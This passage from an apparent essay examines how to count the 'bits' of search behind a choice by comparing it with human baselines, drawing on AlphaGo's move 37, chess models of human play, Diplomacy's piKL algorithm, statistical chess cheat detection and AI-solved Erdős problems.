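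The 13.3 bits are the surprisal of move 37 alone, which equals the bits of search only if no other move was as good. Suppose four other moves were at least as good, and people choose one of the five 20% of the time. The search then gets credit for 2.3 bits under the human baseline and 6.0 under the uniform one, so the human baseline now gives the lower figure. Finding the actual number of bits would require ranking all 325 moves.

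In the same Google Arts & Culture piece, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis says that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but a creative move must also be effective. A pointless move that people play once in 10,000 games has the same 13.3 bits of surprisal as move 37, but almost no bits of search.

A surprisal of 13.3 bits need not be unusual. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. If a typical position offered 100 moves with that probability each, people would play one of them on 1% of their turns, or about twice in a game of 200 moves.

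The figure also depends on whose games the data come from. The version of AlphaGo in Silver (2016), published before the match, included a network trained to predict expert moves using 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, an online playing site. If the 1 in 10,000 came from a similar network, it describes the players on that site, and Lee's closest rivals might have given the move a different probability.

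### Models of human play at a stated rating

Chess has more carefully tested human baselines. Chess sites give each player a rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses, so a model can learn how players of a given strength move.

Limiting how far a strong chess program searches makes it lose as often as a weak human player, but not in the same way, so a weakened program is a poor substitute for a baseline drawn from human play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, each limited in how many moves ahead it could look. These versions chose the same move as the human player in 33% to 41% of positions. The strongest versions were generally the best at predicting players of almost every level, including weak ones.

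The paper's own system, Maia, has nine versions, each trained on 12 million human games from the site Lichess in one rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. The test excluded moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock, and the first ten moves of each game, counting both sides, because players often know these by heart. Maia matched between 46% and 53% of human moves, and each version did best on players near the rating it was trained on. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than the competing engines.

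The choice of rating matters at the level of single moves. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 agreed on the most likely move in only 65% of positions. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses a later model, keeping the position fixed and changing only the rating, across 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. If players below 1100 find a move 1% of the time and players above 2000 find it 16% of the time, the move has a surprisal of 6.6 bits against the weaker group and 2.6 bits against the stronger.

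That later model, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all ratings with one network. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presented Maia-3 and compared all these models on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Model | Human moves matched |
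|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The four best results all come from models that were given earlier moves in the game. Maia-3's accuracy rose substantially when the network was given the previous seven positions, and adding more did not improve it further. A person's next move depends partly on the plan they are already following, so a baseline given only the current board will credit a player with too many bits for carrying out an obvious plan.

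Move-matching accuracy is a poor basis for counting bits, because it measures only how often the model's most probable move is the one the person played. Two models can both match 57% of moves while one assigns its top move a probability of 60% and the other 99%. When the person plays something else, the surprisal is far higher under the second model. A baseline for counting bits needs well-calibrated probabilities for all the moves, including the rare ones.

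### Stronger play that still looks human

A model can match people move by move and still get worse results than they do. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) judged from Lichess ratings that Maia 1900 is hundreds of points weaker than the players it imitates. At low temperatures, though, the weakest Maia versions seem to play better than the people they imitate, because a model that always plays the most popular move leaves out each person's individual blunders.

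The strength of a model that imitates human play matters when the target region is a result, such as winning a game. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent scores about 24% against them, and an equal player scores 50%. Ignoring draws, ten straight wins by a program would count as 10 bits if the reference is real players of the opponent's strength, but almost 21 bits if it is an imitation 200 points too weak.

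Jacob and colleagues reduced this gap by adding search. Their program looks ahead for good moves, with a penalty for departing from the human imitation. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that looking ahead made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, but their settings let the search stray far from the imitation. With a larger penalty, search raised Maia 1900's accuracy on players of its own level from 53.2% to 54.3%. Maia 1100 gained only 0.2 points, which fits the idea that stronger players look further ahead. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of games against the imitation without search and also predicted human moves better than the imitation did.

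They then turned to Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances in which everyone moves at once, in a version without conversation between players. Their algorithm, piKL, gives each player the utility

reward − λ × D(π‖τ)

where π is the player's strategy, τ is the imitation of human play, and λ sets the price of departing from it. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty, and its predictions of human moves were about 6% better. Two programs that had learned by reinforcement learning, without such a penalty, matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves.

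Jacob and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, piKL's divergence from the imitation policy is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is 10 nats (14.4 bits) per turn at λ = 0.1 and 1,443 bits at λ = 0.001, which is too large to be a practical limit. In their experiments, though, each player chose from at most 30 likely actions per turn, drawn from the imitation policy, and choosing one of 30 supplies at most 4.9 bits.

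Departing from ordinary human play by a few bits per turn was enough to quadruple the score. In a pool of eight programs, where an even share of the score is 14.3%, the imitation scored 7.9%, piKL with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9%, and unpenalized search scored 31.3%.

piKL can also use a uniform baseline in place of the human one. It then reduces to a standard economic model of imperfect players, the quantal response equilibrium, in which the probability of an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one. That model treats two equally costly mistakes as equally likely, although people may make one of them all the time and the other almost never.

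### Which human

"What a human would do" leaves several choices open, including how skilled the human is. Yudkowsky's judge, who gives no credit for solutions that seem obvious, implicitly uses their own skill level.

The time a player has also affects the baseline. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) points out that models such as Maia-3 ignore the clock, so they keep playing well when people play worst. Giving the model the remaining time improved its predictions most under time pressure. A baseline that ignores the clock assigns too high a probability to good moves when time is short, so it credits too few bits to a player who finds one with five seconds left.

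A baseline can describe one person or a population. According to *Matilda* (2026), a study of strong players' individual styles, the system Maia4All can predict a particular player's moves after seeing only about 20 of their games. A move that is rare among players of a given rating may be routine for one of them, who should earn few bits for it. The population is the fairer reference for judging whether the move took unusual skill for that rating, and the individual is the better one for judging whether it was out of character.

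Human play also changes over time. *Matilda* describes a Go network from the KataGo project that predicts the moves of human players of a given strength and era. Fan Hui said that AlphaGo's style had freed human players to think differently, so professionals today are probably more likely to play move 37 than they were in 2016. If the probability were now 1 in 100, the move would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits instead of 13.3, with no change in the move or the program that played it.

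The people in the baseline may also have tools. An engine's top-ranked move earns almost no bits if the baseline players can consult an engine. If they can't, a long run of such moves earns enough bits to suggest cheating.

### Detecting computer help in chess

*Otter* (2026) presents a model that accounts for the clock and the last 20 moves, and it lists cheat detection among the uses of predicting human play. The basic test estimates how often an unaided player with the suspect's rating would agree with a strong engine at least as much as the suspect did. The target region is every game with at least that much agreement, and the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability gives the number of bits.

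McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's measurements allow a rough calculation. Stockfish with a search depth of 15 agreed with players rated 1900 on 41.1% of their moves, and with players rated 1100 on about 36%. The calculation assumes that a player agrees with Stockfish on 30 of 40 moves and that the moves are independent. The last row adds a hypothetical player who usually agrees with Stockfish on 50% of moves.

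| Baseline player | Usual agreement | Chance of 30 or more in 40 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1100 | about 36% | 1 in 1.7 million | 21 |
| Rated 1900 | 41% | 1 in 71,000 | 16 |
| Stronger player (hypothetical) | 50% | 1 in 900 | 10 |

The same game is credited with 11 more bits against the weakest baseline than against the strongest. A gifted player whose new account is still underrated can therefore look like a cheater.

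Even 16 bits is weak evidence if nobody had a reason to suspect the player beforehand. Lichess hosted more than a million games a day in 2020, with two players in each. If all of them were honest and rated 1900, about 28 a day would reach this score by luck.

The choice of reference games can change the result as much as the choice of rating:

- **Openings.** Suppose ten of the 40 moves were opening theory that the player had memorized and the engine also prefers. The other 30 moves then need only 20 agreements, which happens about once in 240 games, and the 16 bits drop to 8. This is a good reason to leave openings out of the test, as the Maia researchers did.
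- **Cheats in the reference games.** Suppose 1% of the reference players followed the engine on every move. At least 1% of the reference games would then show 30 or more agreements, so the suspect's game would be worth at most 6.6 bits. The average agreement would hardly move, and someone who checked only the average would miss the problem. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose Lichess partly because it works hard to remove cheats.
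- **The engine.** Stockfish at depth 11 and at depth 15 chose the same move in 69% of positions. A player who copied the depth-11 version throughout would typically agree with the depth-15 version on 27 or 28 moves out of 40, fewer than the suspect here.

A careful cheat who takes help on only three moves is harder to catch, because that help adds about two agreements on average, while luck alone moves the total by about three either way.

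### When the model knows the person too well

A human baseline can stop being useful as models of individuals improve. When a model gives one action a 99.9% probability, a quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from, as discussed in the section on safety. The bit count is also distorted, because every other action has a surprisal of at least about 10 bits, or about 20 if the probability is 99.9999%. With a perfect predictor, the smallest departure would count as infinitely many bits, even if the person would have thought the alternative just as sensible.

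One reply is that the certainty exaggerates how settled the choice was. Many plans go unchosen only because the person happened not to think of them. The proposal is to vary the circumstances slightly and have the model predict the person's choice in each case. For example, the options might be listed in a different order, the person might first think of a few random words, or the room might be slightly warmer. If the person picks plan A in 700 of 1,000 variations, plan B in 250 and plan C in 50, then B has a surprisal of 2 bits and C has 4.3.

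The variations must not bear on the decision. For example, making the room warmer would spoil a prediction of whether someone will put on a jacket. Whoever sets the baseline also has to choose how large the variations are. Larger ones spread the probability more widely and lower the surprisal of unusual actions. The reply therefore gives a usable baseline, but the number of bits depends on the variations chosen.

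Using a population as the baseline avoids much of the problem, because people differ even when each of them is predictable. If 60 of 100 players always choose A and the other 40 always choose B, B has a surprisal of 1.3 bits relative to the group, but infinite surprisal relative to any one of the 60. Current chess models are in any case far from predicting people perfectly, and Maia-3 fails to predict the human move 43% of the time.

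### Problems that nobody has solved

Games have millions of recorded human decisions, but the record for an unsolved research problem contains no human success and usually no count of the failures.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test made of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved. For the test, he picked 68 that he considered important and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300.

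OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models tested solved none. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, often on larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* how often Astra solved each of the five, which gives a rough baseline from Astra's own attempts.

| Problem | Solved | Bits for a solution, against Astra's attempts |
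|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | at most 0.7 (95% confidence) |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | at most 1.1 (95% confidence) |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | about 1 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | about 1.6 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | about 1.6 |

These figures are rough because the attempts had different budgets and setups. The last three probably understate the bits, because the table includes those problems only if some attempt succeeded. Each attempt was also a long search, so the baseline already includes most of the work. Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other problems, about three per problem. Three failures show only that a solution is worth at least 0.7 bits against this baseline.

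The human column of such a table would be empty. Problem 1 asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every selection of them must have a different sum. Erdős posed it in 1931, and Astra disproved his conjecture in 2026. If mathematicians as a group had the same chance of settling it every year, 95 years of failure would put that chance below about 3%, so the answer would be worth at least 5 bits against a year of the whole profession's work. This infers too much from the 95 years, because Bloom chose the problem knowing that it was still open, and a list of open problems will always include some that people were merely unlucky not to solve.

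Another baseline is a single mathematician's attempt at the problem. If 1,000 people had each made a serious, independent attempt and failed, the chance of success per attempt would be below about 0.3%, and a solution would count for at least 8.4 bits. But nobody has counted the attempts, and they were hardly independent, since mathematicians read one another's papers and try the same methods. As with plain samples, failures set no upper limit on the bits.

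The number of attempts also varies widely between problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions were simple changes to well-known techniques. A competent specialist might have solved one of those in a week, so an AI solution would be worth only a few bits. In an earlier announcement about its *FrontierMath* set of open problems, Epoch AI asked how hard people had previously tried to solve the ones that AI solved. Most of Bloom's 68 problems have had decades of attention, which makes it more plausible that the probability of a human solution is low but doesn't measure that probability. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that some may still have surprisingly simple solutions.

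Problem 74 shows how hard it is to estimate the probability that a human would find an answer, even after seeing it. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether a certain kind of infinite network exists, and suspected that it does. Astra proved that it doesn't, using what Adamczewski and Bloom call an elementary argument, and succeeded on every attempt. Perhaps few people had looked closely, or perhaps many had but spent their time trying to build the network because Erdős expected it to exist. In the second case, expertise lowered the chance of finding the answer, as it did for move 37.

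The human baseline also depends on the form of the answer. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, the proof was 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A mathematician might well find the 18-page proof but would have almost no chance of producing the Lean version alone. Against a human baseline, the same result could earn far more bits as a Lean proof than as a written one.

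Once someone publishes a solution, any mathematician can look it up, so its bits against a human baseline fall to almost nothing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month. A human baseline for these problems therefore needs a date. The natural choice is August 2026, when nobody had solved any of them, but that is also when the human probability is hardest to estimate.
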